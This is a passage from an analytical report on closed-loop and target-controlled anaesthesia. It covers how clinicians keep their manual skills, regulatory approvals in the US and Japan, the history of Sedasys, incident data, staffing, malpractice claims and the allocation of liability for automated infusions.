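**Scheduled manual cases.** Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice". According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, the American aviation regulator recommends giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann's study supports this, as it found that recent practice was important.

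In the Polish study, 47% of the procedures analysed after the centres introduced AI were still unassisted, yet detection in those procedures fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it, so such work may not be enough on its own to preserve skill. The evidence is mixed, however, because the Japanese centre also divided its procedures between AI-assisted and unassisted work and saw no decline.

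Manual anaesthetics would at least be easy to schedule, and trials have not shown that patients fare worse with them. The earlier estimates were 7 changes to the propofol target an hour and 4.6 hours of maintenance a day. At those rates, a trainee would make about 32 changes in a week with one manual day and 160 in a fully manual week, but nobody knows how many a trainee needs.

Simulator drills can include failures too rare or dangerous to practise on patients. Patient Safety Solutions recommends letting trainees experience automation failures, and AHRQ PSNet's *Automation failures and patient safety*, a US government summary of a review of anaesthesiology, supports training and demonstrations of competence. Infusion problems are common enough to justify some practice. In a survey at a London hospital, 64% of 39 respondents had seen an error with intravenous anaesthesia (Woodward, Carrannante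 and Dua, 2024, *PRESS (Propofol, Remifentanil, Electricity/EEG, Setup and Setting) to Start*).

Drills can become too predictable. Pilots in Casner's study who said they practised puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than those who did not. Casner's team suspects that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Anaesthetic drills should therefore vary the fault and sometimes leave out the alarm, so that clinicians learn to compare the pump rate, the BIS and the patient instead of memorising a response.

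A useful display would show the controller's target, the current dose, the dose the drug model expected and any limit the controller has reached. In the leak example, it would show that the patient apparently needed twice as much propofol as before. This addresses over-reliance more directly than manual practice does. However, Bainbridge argues that operators will not keep watching a display if the computer hardly ever fails, so the software should sound an alarm when the dose differs greatly from the expected one. The alarm should probably also tell the clinician what to check, since many pilots in Casner's study noticed a fault but did not compare the other instruments. No trial of such a display in anaesthesia has come to light, and frequent false alarms could lead clinicians to ignore it.

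**Graded handover to manual control.** If the BIS signal fails, the fallback to TCI described earlier lets the clinician review the recent doses, examine the patient and choose a new target before taking over completely. This addresses the shortage of time that Bainbridge describes and uses only functions that existing systems have. It would not help with a leaking line, because TCI cannot detect the leak and the clinician has to find it and restore delivery at once. The simulator trial proposed above could test both situations by comparing abrupt and graded handovers and measuring how long the simulated patient spends too lightly or too deeply anaesthetised.

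## Automated anaesthesia in routine use

Hardly any hospitals have a closed-loop propofol system, so few could try these remedies with one today. The automation anaesthesiologists use most is either TCI, which gets no feedback from the patient, or a system that controls an inhaled anaesthetic.

### What regulators have approved

TCI is routine in much of the world. *Target-Controlled Infusions* (2016), an article on the rules for approving it, describes the technique as approved worldwide except in the United States. Manufacturers still update their TCI pumps. Fresenius Kabi's *Agilia® SP TIVA WiFi* describes a pump that includes the Eleveld model, a drug model meant to suit a wide range of patients.

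TCI was still unavailable in the United States in November 2026. Guests on TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded at a conference in San Diego, said the reason was mainly commercial. A company would have to pay for a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and departments would then have to adopt the technique. An American hospital that bought a closed-loop system would therefore go straight from manual infusion to full feedback control, and its clinicians would have no experience of TCI to fall back on.

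Seger and Cannesson wrote in 2020 that the United States had approved no truly automated closed-loop system for commercial use. They expected automation to become the norm in operating rooms within ten years. There has been no known US approval of a closed-loop infusion system for general anaesthesia since then, so their forecast looks too optimistic for infusions, at least there.

AsisTIVA is the clearest case of a closed-loop infusion system on the market. AMED, the Japanese agency that funded its development, dates its commercial release to July 2023. The French and Italian systems described earlier came from research teams. Liu and colleagues tested CONCERT-CL in Chinese hospitals, but no record of its approval for sale has been found.

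| Technology | United States | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TCI | Not available | Approved in most countries |
| Closed-loop infusion for general anaesthesia | No known approval | On sale in Japan since 2023; research systems in Europe; trials in China |
| Automated control of inhaled anaesthetic | Approved in March 2022 | Available in Europe since 2010 and now in over 100 countries |
| Sedasys, for light propofol sedation | Approved in 2013, withdrawn in 2016 | Approved in the European Union and Canada |

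### Japan's conditions for AsisTIVA

PMDA recommended approval in August 2022 on the condition that anaesthesiologists first learn how the software works and what to do in an emergency, and follow guidelines from their professional societies. It also allowed use in patients with nerve blocks, reasoning that the software's operating principle would still apply, but required a warning that the main trial had excluded these patients.

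The regulator was less satisfied with the safety data. Only two patients in the automated group had serious illness (class 3 on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale), and most operations were fairly short. PMDA required a follow-up survey, which Nihon Kohden had not planned. It will cover 150 patients, half of them in class 3, at two hospitals.

The company based the size of the survey on the trial, in which 3 of 60 patients (5%) had an adverse event that the software might have caused. With a risk of 5%, the chance of seeing at least one case among 59 patients is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95%. The company raised the number to 75 in each half to allow for dropouts. This is enough to find common problems, but if a harm affects 1 patient in 1,000, the whole survey has only a 14% chance of including a case. The survey period is four years and eight months, so results are unlikely before 2027.

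AsisTIVA has spread slowly. In *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA*, Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues (2025) report that three university hospitals were certified to use it: Tohoku, Tokushima and Fukui, where researchers developed it. They describe Tokushima's first case, which went well. Researchers have also begun to use the software in other experiments. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a trial with 79 fairly healthy patients, AsisTIVA controlled the anaesthetic while the investigators compared automatic with manual fluid infusion.

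### Automated control of inhaled anaesthetic

The only automated system for general anaesthesia with a long record of routine use is GE Healthcare's End-tidal Control (Et Control), software that controls the anaesthetic vapour on one of the company's anaesthesia machines. According to Brusco (2022), it first appeared in Europe in 2010 and is now used in more than 100 countries. Innolitics' *Et Control*, a copy of the FDA's summary of the evidence, gives the American approval date as 17 March 2022 and lists no advisory panel meeting. GE Healthcare (2022) said at the time that no other manufacturer had approval for such a system in the United States.

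"End-tidal" refers to the last part of each exhaled breath, which comes from deep in the lungs. The concentration of anaesthetic in this part of the breath is a good guide to the concentration in the blood. According to FDA's *Et Control*, the clinician sets targets for exhaled oxygen and anaesthetic. The software measures both with every breath and keeps adjusting the gas mixer and the vaporiser (the part that adds anaesthetic to the gas) to reach the targets.

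Clinicians express the anaesthetic target in units of minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the exhaled concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. MAC falls with age, and a common formula estimates it by multiplying the value for a 40-year-old by 10 to the power of −0.00269 × (age − 40). Sevoflurane's MAC of 1.8% at age 40 becomes about 1.4% at age 80, so an older patient needs less of the drug to reach the same target in MAC units.

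The software also controls the flow of fresh gas. An anaesthesia machine removes carbon dioxide from exhaled gas and returns the rest to the patient. A low fresh flow wastes little anaesthetic but changes the mixture slowly. If the tubing and lungs hold 6 litres, and we ignore what the body absorbs, a flow of 0.5 litres a minute takes 12 minutes to bring the mixture 63% of the way to a new concentration, while 6 litres a minute takes one minute. The controller can use a high flow to reach a target and a low one to hold it. A "purge" function clears the anaesthetic to speed up waking.

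Shahid Ali, who directs cardiac anaesthesia at a veterans' hospital in Houston, told TopMedTalk in October 2026 that safety features switch off the automation when parameters are unsafe. The clinician then has to control the gas flow and the vaporiser by hand.

Et Control uses feedback from the drug's concentration, not from its effect on the brain. This is an advantage over TCI, which only predicts a concentration, but Et Control can't detect that a patient needs more anaesthetic than others of the same age. Brusco writes that the software holds its targets "regardless of hemodynamic and metabolic status changes". So if a patient bleeds and their blood pressure drops, the machine keeps delivering the chosen concentration until a clinician lowers the target.

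GE Healthcare says that the software reduces manual inputs, and clinicians in the trial described earlier did make about half as many adjustments. But much of the company's marketing is about the lower costs and greenhouse gas emissions that come from using less anaesthetic. A hospital can gain these benefits without changing its staffing, which may help explain why the product has met less resistance than Sedasys did.

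### Sedasys

Sedasys, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave propofol during colonoscopy and examinations of the upper gut. It was designed for minimal to moderate sedation, in which the patient can still respond, which is a simpler task than general anaesthesia. It monitored breathing and oxygen and could reduce or stop the drug if sedation became too deep. Its main selling point was that a doctor or nurse without training in general anaesthesia could use it.

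The FDA took about four years to accept this idea. In 2009, its advisers supported approving Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted sedation system, provided that the label required a three-person team, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The FDA rejected the device anyway. The European Union and Canada then approved it, according to Becker's ASC Review's *J&J's Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System*.

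The FDA and Johnson & Johnson disagreed about the comparison group. In the main trial, which Pambianco and colleagues published in 2011, 1,000 patients received either Sedasys or the sedatives that endoscopy teams normally gave. Adverse events occurred in 5.8% of the Sedasys group and 8.7% of the comparison group. *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that the FDA wanted data with anaesthesiologists in the control group, and that the company said the agency had never mentioned this before the rejection.

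The trial reasonably compared Sedasys with the care that many patients would otherwise have received. But the device was also meant to replace anaesthesiologists who gave propofol, and the trial could not show whether it was as safe as they were. Only about 500 patients were sedated with the device, so a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would probably not have occurred even once.

Johnson & Johnson appealed, and an agreement followed (FDAnews, *J&J's Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter*, 2012). The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for healthy adults having routine procedures. It required training for users, access to an anaesthesia professional for consultation, and two further studies after the launch. Today's Medical Developments (2013) reports that 99% of Sedasys patients recovered from sedation within 10 minutes and that doctors were more satisfied with it than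 with their usual method.

Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) puts the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 with the machine and $2,000 without it. Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* estimates the potential American market at 15 million procedures. At a saving of $1,800 per procedure, the total would be $27 billion. The real saving would have been far smaller, since many patients already had sedation without an anaesthesiologist, but even a fraction of that sum would have mattered to the profession.

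The American Society of Anesthesiologists campaigned against the machine but, according to Engadget, backed down once the device was limited to routine procedures such as colonoscopy. Gizmodo Australia reports that only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016.

Ethicon's withdrawal of Sedasys is poor evidence that the machine was dangerous. AORN (2024), an American association of operating-room nurses, reports that Ethicon denied that safety played any part. The company had an obvious reason to say so, but the known recall does not contradict it. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a database kept by investigative journalists, records that Ethicon began a recall in May 2015 after finding that disinfecting methods not in the instructions had degraded the control unit's plastic. The FDA put this recall in Class I, its most serious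 category, but the fault did not involve how the machine chose doses.

The commercial failure also does not show whether Sedasys would have been safe in wide use, because four hospitals would not have treated enough patients to reveal a rare harm. Hemmerling and colleagues, who favour automation, objected on technical grounds that a machine could not increase sedation in anticipation of an uncomfortable part of the procedure, as a clinician can.

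Sedasys sold poorly, but it is not certain why. Opposition from anaesthesiologists may have discouraged hospitals from buying it. The FDA also required an anaesthesia professional to be available, which reduced the saving, and a hospital gains nothing by removing an anaesthesiologist whose fee the patient's insurer pays separately. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* adds that the company was restructuring its whole device business at the time.

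Anaesthesiologists had a financial interest in opposing Sedasys, but this does not make their safety argument wrong. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and a team without anaesthetic training might be slow to respond. Seger and Cannesson suggest that practitioners may also oppose automation because they see it as a threat to their purpose and professional identity. AsisTIVA avoided this conflict because PMDA required an anaesthesiologist to use it, but that requirement also removes the labour saving that was supposed to sell Sedasys.

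### Incidents

The best information on patients who wake during surgery comes from the 5th National Audit Project (NAP5) in the UK and Ireland, whose main findings Pandit and colleagues reported in 2014. Hospitals passed on every report of accidental awareness they received from patients over a year, and a separate survey estimated how many anaesthetics they had given. There was about one report for every 19,600 anaesthetics. The rate was about 1 in 8,200 when patients received a muscle relaxant and 1 in 135,900 when they did not.

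These rates are far lower than the 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 420 that Short and colleagues cite for major surgery. Researchers in clinical studies usually ask patients directly about awareness, whereas NAP5 counted only those who reported it unprompted. The patients in those studies were also at higher risk.

In NAP5, a common cause of awareness during intravenous anaesthesia was failure to deliver the intended dose, for instance because a line leaked or came out of the vein. Other cases involved the low, fixed-rate infusions mentioned earlier. A closed loop should help with those but not with a leak. The difference in rates also shows how dangerous a leak is for a patient who has had a relaxant, as all AsisTIVA patients have, because someone who is paralysed cannot move to show that they are awake.

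About two-thirds of the cases of awareness in NAP5 arose at induction or emergence, and one-third during maintenance. Closed loops operate mostly during maintenance. If they prevented every case in that phase, they would prevent awareness in roughly one patient in 59,000.

Recalls are harder to interpret. In the FDA list of infusion-pump recalls, Fresenius Kabi's American company appears nine times between April 2023 and February 2025, six of them for Class I recalls. These recalls are not evidence about the safety of TCI, which the company could not sell in the United States. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the list does not include the number of pumps in use or infusions given. A manufacturer with many recalls may have more pumps in hospitals or report faults more readily.

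Published reports on closed-loop infusion contain few incidents. PMDA found no malfunctions in the AsisTIVA trial and no serious adverse events that the software might have caused, and Kawanishi and colleagues reported no adverse effects in their first case. There appears to be no public count of the problems with AsisTIVA since its launch or of the operations in which hospitals have used it. Without both numbers, the lack of reported accidents is only mildly reassuring.

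### Guidance for future devices

In 2023, the FDA completed its guidance on such machines, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. The guidance covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. It is not binding, so companies may show that a device is safe in another way.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider the sensor, the controller and the pump or other delivery device as a single system, since an error in one can spread to the others. They should test how the system handles differences between patients, delays and false readings, and justify any reliance on simulated patients. The device should also have a safe fallback for when automatic control can't continue, and manufacturers should check that users understand what the device is doing and can take over. These recommendations address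 many of the failures described earlier, such as a lost BIS signal, but do not require evidence about burnout or staffing.

American policy may soon become more favourable to automation. Loading Dose AI's *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026), a newsletter for clinicians, describes a federal plan published on 13 November 2026 that would require clinical AI to do better than current care and would allow it more autonomy as evidence accumulates. The FDA might judge some systems by their competence, much as hospitals check doctors' credentials. The plan is not a rule and does not by itself change any approval.

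The same issue, dated 30 November, reports on a narrative review that graded ten uses of AI in anaesthesia by the strength of their evidence and rated only two as ready for cautious use. That total does not show how drug delivery was graded, and a grade for AI might not apply to existing closed loops anyway. AsisTIVA, for example, repeatedly fits an S-shaped curve to the patient's BIS readings and predicted propofol concentrations, then reads off the concentration that should give the target BIS. Many people would call this ordinary control engineering. The review's grade would matter more for the learned controllers described earlier, most of which nobody has yet tested on patients.

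### Staffing after adoption

No hospital appears to have published figures on staffing, working hours or resignations before and after it adopted automated infusion. AMED writes that AsisTIVA "helps reduce anesthesiologist workload", and Kawanishi and colleagues write that it lets anaesthesiologists focus on other parts of their work, but neither gives data on staff. University hospitals were the first to get the software, although the shortage is worst outside the cities.

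Et Control would be easier to study, since hospitals have had it for up to 16 years. A researcher could compare rotas and staff turnover between departments that bought it early and departments that bought it late. Any effect would probably be small, because the software saves only a few adjustments an hour.

Japan has some evidence on delegating anaesthesiologists' work to other staff. For the government-funded study *臨床工学技士による麻酔管理補助業務に関する調査研究*, Aoki (2024) visited four hospitals where clinical engineering technicians assist anaesthesiologists. The hospitals reported less mental and physical strain on doctors, a faster response to emergency surgery, more operations and no serious incidents.

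Aoki had no comparison group and chose hospitals that already had experience with the arrangement, so the benefits may be overstated. Technicians can also do much that a pump controller can't, such as prepare equipment and fetch help. Still, the increase in operations suggests that hospitals use at least some of the freed time to treat more patients. Doctors at these four hospitals reported less strain despite the extra operations, perhaps because the technicians gave them more help.

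## Malpractice claims and liability for automated infusions

Insurers' files suggest that automation would reduce malpractice claims only slightly, even if it makes anaesthesia safer as advocates expect, because most claims concern tasks that a pump controller leaves to clinicians. An injured patient can also sue the controller's manufacturer, which complicates the question of who pays.

### What patients claim for

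In *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study*, Ranum classified 587 anaesthesia claims that The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, closed between 2013 and 2018. The study excluded pain medicine claims. The company counts any written demand for payment as a claim.

| Main allegation | Claims | Share of all 587 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor management of a patient under anaesthesia | 145 | 25% |
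| Damage to teeth | 128 | 22% |
| Poor performance of an anaesthetic procedure | 126 | 21% |
| Poor positioning of the patient | 29 | 5% |
| Poor management of a surgical patient | 25 | 4% |
| Poor performance of another treatment | 15 | 3% |
| Everything else | 119 | 20% |

Tooth damage usually happens when a clinician puts in a breathing tube. Most of the procedure claims also concern work done by hand: 46% involved breathing tubes, 27% injections around nerves in the limbs or trunk, and 14% injections into the spinal canal. The dental and procedure claims together make up 43% of the total, and an infusion controller would have prevented hardly any of them.

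The 145 management claims are more relevant. They arose mainly from complications of the lungs, heart and nervous system, which Ranum attributes to illnesses the patients already had. Some involved missed warnings. In one case, staff assumed that a low oxygen reading was an equipment fault, but the breathing circuit had disconnected. In another, a patient received a muscle relaxant while the anaesthetic gas was still off, and was awake but paralysed for a time. A machine that controls the vapour, or just a BIS monitor with an alarm, might have caught that mistake.

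Inadequate assessment before surgery was another cause. Some anaesthesiologists told the insurer they had felt pressure to go ahead after only a cursory look at the patient's history. A hospital that used automated infusion to open more rooms could increase that pressure, and with it the number of claims.

### How many claims better dosing could prevent

Reviewers identified the selection and management of therapy as a factor in 44% of the management claims (about 64 of 145). This is the factor most likely to include badly chosen doses. Preventing all of these claims would reduce the total of 587 by about 11%.

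That figure is only a rough upper limit, because other categories may include some dosing errors. Therapy was also a factor in 8% of the procedure claims. Adding those 10 claims raises the limit to 13%, and a few of the 119 unsorted claims might also count.

Automated infusion could prevent a much smaller share of the claims. Most of the 64 claims concern how clinicians handled complications during surgery, and others concern the type of anaesthesia they chose. Most Americans who have general anaesthesia receive an inhaled drug, so a propofol controller would not have been in use for them. AsisTIVA also excludes the most seriously ill patients.

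As a rough estimate, we can assume that a quarter of the 64 claims concerned the dose of an anaesthetic, that a third of those patients were receiving propofol by infusion, and that closed-loop control would have prevented half of their injuries. It would then have prevented the injuries in fewer than three claims (64 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2), or about 0.5% of the total. These fractions are guesses. Doubling all three gives 21 claims, or 4%.

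Counting claims may understate the cost of these injuries, because the patient's injury was severe in 62% of management claims, compared with 16% of the other non-dental claims. Management claims therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the severe injuries. If therapy was a factor in 44% of those as well, automated infusion could prevent at most about 28% of severe injuries. The actual share is expected to be much lower, for the same reasons as with claims overall. Severe injuries matter to insurers because large payments have become more common: 36% of payments exceeded $500,000 in 2018, up from 19% in 2009.

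### Oversedation claims

Automation might have more scope to prevent drug-related claims. Urman, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Safety in Anesthesiology*, reviewed 140 such claims against anaesthesia providers, which a national insurer closed between 2012 and 2022. The patient died in 57 of them. The most common pattern, in 40 claims (29%), was oversedation that stopped the patient's breathing and sometimes the heart. The average claim cost $704,000 and the median $312,000, because a minority of very expensive claims raised the average.

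The claims came from both hospitals and outpatient centres, but the setting matters less than whether the patient was on a ventilator. During general anaesthesia with AsisTIVA, a ventilator breathes for the patient and continues to supply oxygen even if too much propofol causes dangerously low blood pressure. Oversedation stops the breathing of patients who have no ventilator, such as those having a colonoscopy under sedation or recovering from surgery with opioids in their blood. Closed-loop systems for general anaesthesia would therefore probably have prevented few of these 40 injuries.

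Sedasys was designed for people who breathe for themselves and might have helped some of these patients, but it is no longer on sale. Better monitoring is simpler and may work as well. In a 2006 review of 121 claims from sedation by anaesthesia staff, Bhananker and colleagues judged that better monitoring, including measurement of exhaled carbon dioxide, could have prevented nearly half of the injuries caused by depressed breathing.

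### Why claims do not give injury rates

Claims files can't be used to calculate an injury rate because they don't show how many patients anaesthesiologists treated or how many they injured. But the insurer knows how many anaesthesiologists it covers, so Ranum can report a claim rate of 3 to 6 a year per 100 full-time anaesthesiologists.

Most injured patients never claim. In New York hospitals in 1984, according to a study that Localio and colleagues published in 1991, fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Patients also bring claims when nobody was negligent. The number of claims therefore depends on three things:

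claims = anaesthetics × risk of injury × chance that an injured patient claims

If a million anaesthetics each carried an injury risk of 1 in 10,000, and 2% of injuries led to a claim, there would be 100 injuries and two claims. If automation halved the injuries but the chance of a claim rose to 4%, perhaps because patients distrust machines, the insurer would still see two claims even though 50 fewer patients had been harmed.

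Claims data also lag behind changes in technology, since a claim may close years after the operation. The rate of claims against The Doctors Company's anaesthesiologists stayed level from 2005 to 2013 and then fell slightly. Ranum concludes that new technology has hardly changed the safety of anaesthesia in more than a decade. That conclusion is too strong, because the same trend could appear if care became safer while patients became sicker.

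### Burnout and lawsuits

Automation might also reduce claims indirectly by reducing burnout, but only if burnt-out anaesthesiologists injure more patients or are more likely to provoke a claim when something goes wrong.

In a national survey that Tawfik and colleagues published in 2018, about one in ten American physicians reported a major medical error in the previous three months. The odds of reporting one were 2.2 times as high among those with burnout. But a serious error can itself cause burnout, and physicians with burnout may be quicker to call an event an error. The survey also measured errors rather than malpractice claims, and errors seldom lead to claims.

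Balch and colleagues studied lawsuits directly in a survey of 7,164 American surgeons, published in 2011. About a quarter had been involved in a malpractice suit in the previous two years. Burnout was weakly associated with a recent suit after adjustment for depression and other factors (odds ratio 1.17), but surgeons may differ from anaesthesiologists.

A generous calculation shows how little it could matter. Assume that burnout causes the whole association, that 1.17 is a ratio of risks, and that 67.7% of anaesthesiologists are burnt out, the higher of the two figures in the 2022 survey by Afonso's team. The share of claims due to burnout is then

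(0.677 × 0.17) / (1 + 0.677 × 0.17) ≈ 10%

If automation relieved burnout in one affected anaesthesiologist in ten, it would prevent about 1% of claims.

The association may also arise because lawsuits cause burnout. This is plausible because a suit usually arrives months or years after the operation, so many of the surgeons who were burnt out during the survey may have been well when they treated the patient who sued. But Balch's team asked about burnout and lawsuits at the same time, and long hours could contribute to both.

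A patient's injury may harm the anaesthesiologist as much as a lawsuit does. In a survey of American anaesthesiologists published by Gazoni and colleagues in 2012, 84% had been involved in at least one unexpected death or serious injury during their careers, and 19% said they had never fully recovered from the most memorable one. Preventing injuries might therefore protect anaesthesiologists' mental health even when the patient would not have sued.

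An insurer could test whether burnout makes claims more likely, and whether claims cause burnout, by giving its anaesthesiologists a burnout questionnaire every year and comparing the answers with the dates of later claims. For the first question, it would follow anaesthesiologists who had not recently been sued. At 4 claims per 100 anaesthesiologists a year, about 12% would face a claim over three years. Detecting a rise to 14% among those with burnout would take about 4,400 people with burnout and 4,400 without. For the second question, the insurer would compare the change in exhaustion scores after a claim with the change among similar colleagues who had not been sued.

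### Who is liable for an overdose

Automation could also change who pays for an injury. The example below applies general principles of American law, whose details vary by state.

A woman is having bowel surgery. A closed-loop system controls her propofol, a nurse anaesthetist is in the room, and the anaesthesiologist, who is supervising three rooms, is with another patient.

- At 10:00, activity in her forehead muscles raises the BIS reading from 48 to 68, although she is still deeply unconscious. The controller increases the propofol.
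- At 10:05, her average blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg.
- At 10:15, the nurse stops the infusion and gives a drug to raise the pressure.
- She wakes with permanent brain damage.

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a clinician owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and caused her injury by doing so. The duty is clear, so the dispute would be about the ten minutes between the fall in blood pressure and the nurse's response. If expert witnesses agreed that a careful nurse would have acted by 10:08, the nurse probably fell short. The patient would also have to show that the seven extra minutes caused the brain injury, so her claim against the nurse would fail if the injury was already inevitable at 10:08.

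Supervising several rooms at once is accepted practice in the United States, so the anaesthesiologist's absence is not negligent in itself. The patient would need to prove a more specific failing, such as choosing the device for an unsuitable patient, not checking on the patient often enough, or being too far away to respond to a call. Some courts might also hold the anaesthesiologist liable for the nurse's negligence if he or she controlled or employed the nurse.

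**Product liability** concerns the device. The patient could argue that her unit differed from the intended design (a manufacturing defect), that the design itself was unsafe, or that the manufacturer gave inadequate warnings. The design argument is probably her strongest. The Colombian system described earlier accounts for muscle activity when it sets the propofol dose, so she could say that a safer design was feasible. The manufacturer would reply that its instructions told clinicians to check for muscle activity before trusting a high BIS.

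In the United States, regulatory approval can prevent a patient's claim against a device manufacturer from reaching a jury. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims against the makers of devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Sedasys had this approval. A patient can still sue over conduct that broke the FDA's requirements and also breached state law, but generally can't ask a jury to decide that the approved design was unsafe.

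A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, though many anaesthesiologists work for separate companies. It can also be liable for its own negligence, such as failing to train staff, maintain the sensor or provide enough supervisors. A claim of the second kind would be stronger if records showed that managers raised the supervision ratio when they bought the device without checking how long supervisors took to reach a patient.

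Changing one fact can shift most of the blame:

| Change to the case | Who becomes more exposed | Main point in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An alarm sounded at 10:02 and the nurse silenced it | The nurse, and the nurse's employer | Whether the alarm gave a clear warning or staff had learned to ignore frequent false ones |
| The sensor was faulty when it left the factory | The sensor's manufacturer | Whether the fault caused the false reading, and whether a careful nurse would have noticed it anyway |
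| The hospital required the device despite the anaesthesiologist's objection | The hospital | Whether it ignored a known risk, and whether staff could still switch to manual control |
| The nurse called at 10:05 and nobody came until 10:15 | The anaesthesiologist and the hospital | Whether the anaesthesiologist had taken on too many rooms |

The manufacturer can still be liable when staff ignore an alarm. If the software sounded dozens of false alarms a day, the patient could argue that its designers should have expected staff to stop responding. Clinicians can also be liable even if the hospital requires them to use the device, because they still have to watch the patient's blood pressure.

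Several parties can share the blame. Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and finds the manufacturer 60% and the nurse 40% responsible. In some states, each pays only its own share, so the nurse owes $400,000. If federal law bars the claim against the manufacturer but the state still lets the jury assign the manufacturer a share, the patient may never recover the other $600,000. In states where one defendant can owe the full amount, the nurse's insurer might have to pay the manufacturer's share as well.

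These rules don't necessarily reduce an anaesthesiologist's legal risk when a machine takes over the dosing. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says health-care providers in most American states remain liable when they use an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, says courts increasingly hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

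The one medical lawsuit that Bettelheim describes fits Anderson's account better. In a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That defence is less convincing for a closed loop, because the infusion controller changes the dose itself, perhaps every few seconds, without anyone approving each change. A manufacturer could still argue that the clinician chose the target and could have stopped the infusion at any time.

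*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from the nurses' malpractice insurance programme NSO, recommends considering how likely an error is, how much chance people have to catch it, how much harm it could do, and how easily a patient could win compensation. People have little chance to catch an infusion controller's errors, since an overdose can do harm within minutes. NSO advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification (the developer's promise to cover their losses), adequate insurance for the developer, and freedom from the disclaimers in its terms of use. The Alabama case gives hospitals good reason to insist that the disclaimers not apply to them.

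### Device logs and juries

A closed loop can record its readings and doses throughout an operation, so the patient's lawyers would have far more detail than in a handwritten chart. In the example above, they could see from the log when muscle activity increased, how fast the pump ran, and whether anyone silenced an alarm.

Either side could use the same log as evidence. It would hurt a nurse who left an alarm unanswered for ten minutes and protect one who switched to manual control within 30 seconds. The manufacturer could use it to show that the software followed its specification, and the patient could use it to show that the software raised the dose while the monitor was reporting strong muscle activity.

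Anaesthesiologists could benefit from automatic logs, which are harder to dispute than other records. Insufficient documentation was a factor in 18% of the procedure claims that Ranum analysed, and in a separate case reviewers suspected fabrication because the records did not fit the clinical picture. But an automatic log does not record what the clinician saw or why they overrode the machine, so an override may look careless years later unless the clinician wrote a short note at the time.

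Logs can also be misleading. If the pump's clock runs four minutes behind the hospital's, a prompt response can look late. Software may overwrite old data, or store it in a form that only the manufacturer can read. A hospital should synchronise the clocks, save the log after any serious event, and secure access to the complete data in its purchase contract.

*Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports research with mock juries suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice case. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in an experiment where participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When AI had detected the bleed, 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when AI had also missed it.

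In an experiment published in 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose. Doctors advised to give standard care could reduce their legal risk by accepting the advice. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect them in the same way.

An anaesthesiologist who turns off a closed loop shortly before a patient is injured might face similar suspicion. The comparison is imperfect because radiologists and prescribers can consider a recommendation before they act, whereas a closed loop has already changed the dose by the time the anaesthesiologist considers it. Participants in these experiments also read short descriptions, while real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate. There appears to be no such experiment on automated infusion. A useful study would vary whether the anaesthesiologist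 left the loop running or switched it off, and whether the log contained a reason.

Legal risk could also push anaesthesiologists towards automation. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI. If most departments used closed-loop systems, a patient who had been aware during a manual infusion could argue that a careful anaesthesiologist would have used a closed loop. That argument would be weak today, since hardly any hospitals have the technology and trials have not shown that it prevents awareness.

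### American proposals to shift liability

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move some of this risk away from doctors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an AMA issue brief published in October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, AI developers and health-care organisations. The brief also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses, the reverse of the protection that NSO recommends.

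The brief was an analysis, but in November the AMA adopted a formal policy. The association's announcement, AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguishes between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. Loading Dose AI summarises the terms on liability:

- If a defective AI product harms a patient although the physician used it as intended and exercised sound judgement, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable.
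- If a hospital or insurer requires the use of the product, that organisation and the vendor should be liable.
- The law should protect a physician who declines to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation.

The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance, according to Bettelheim.

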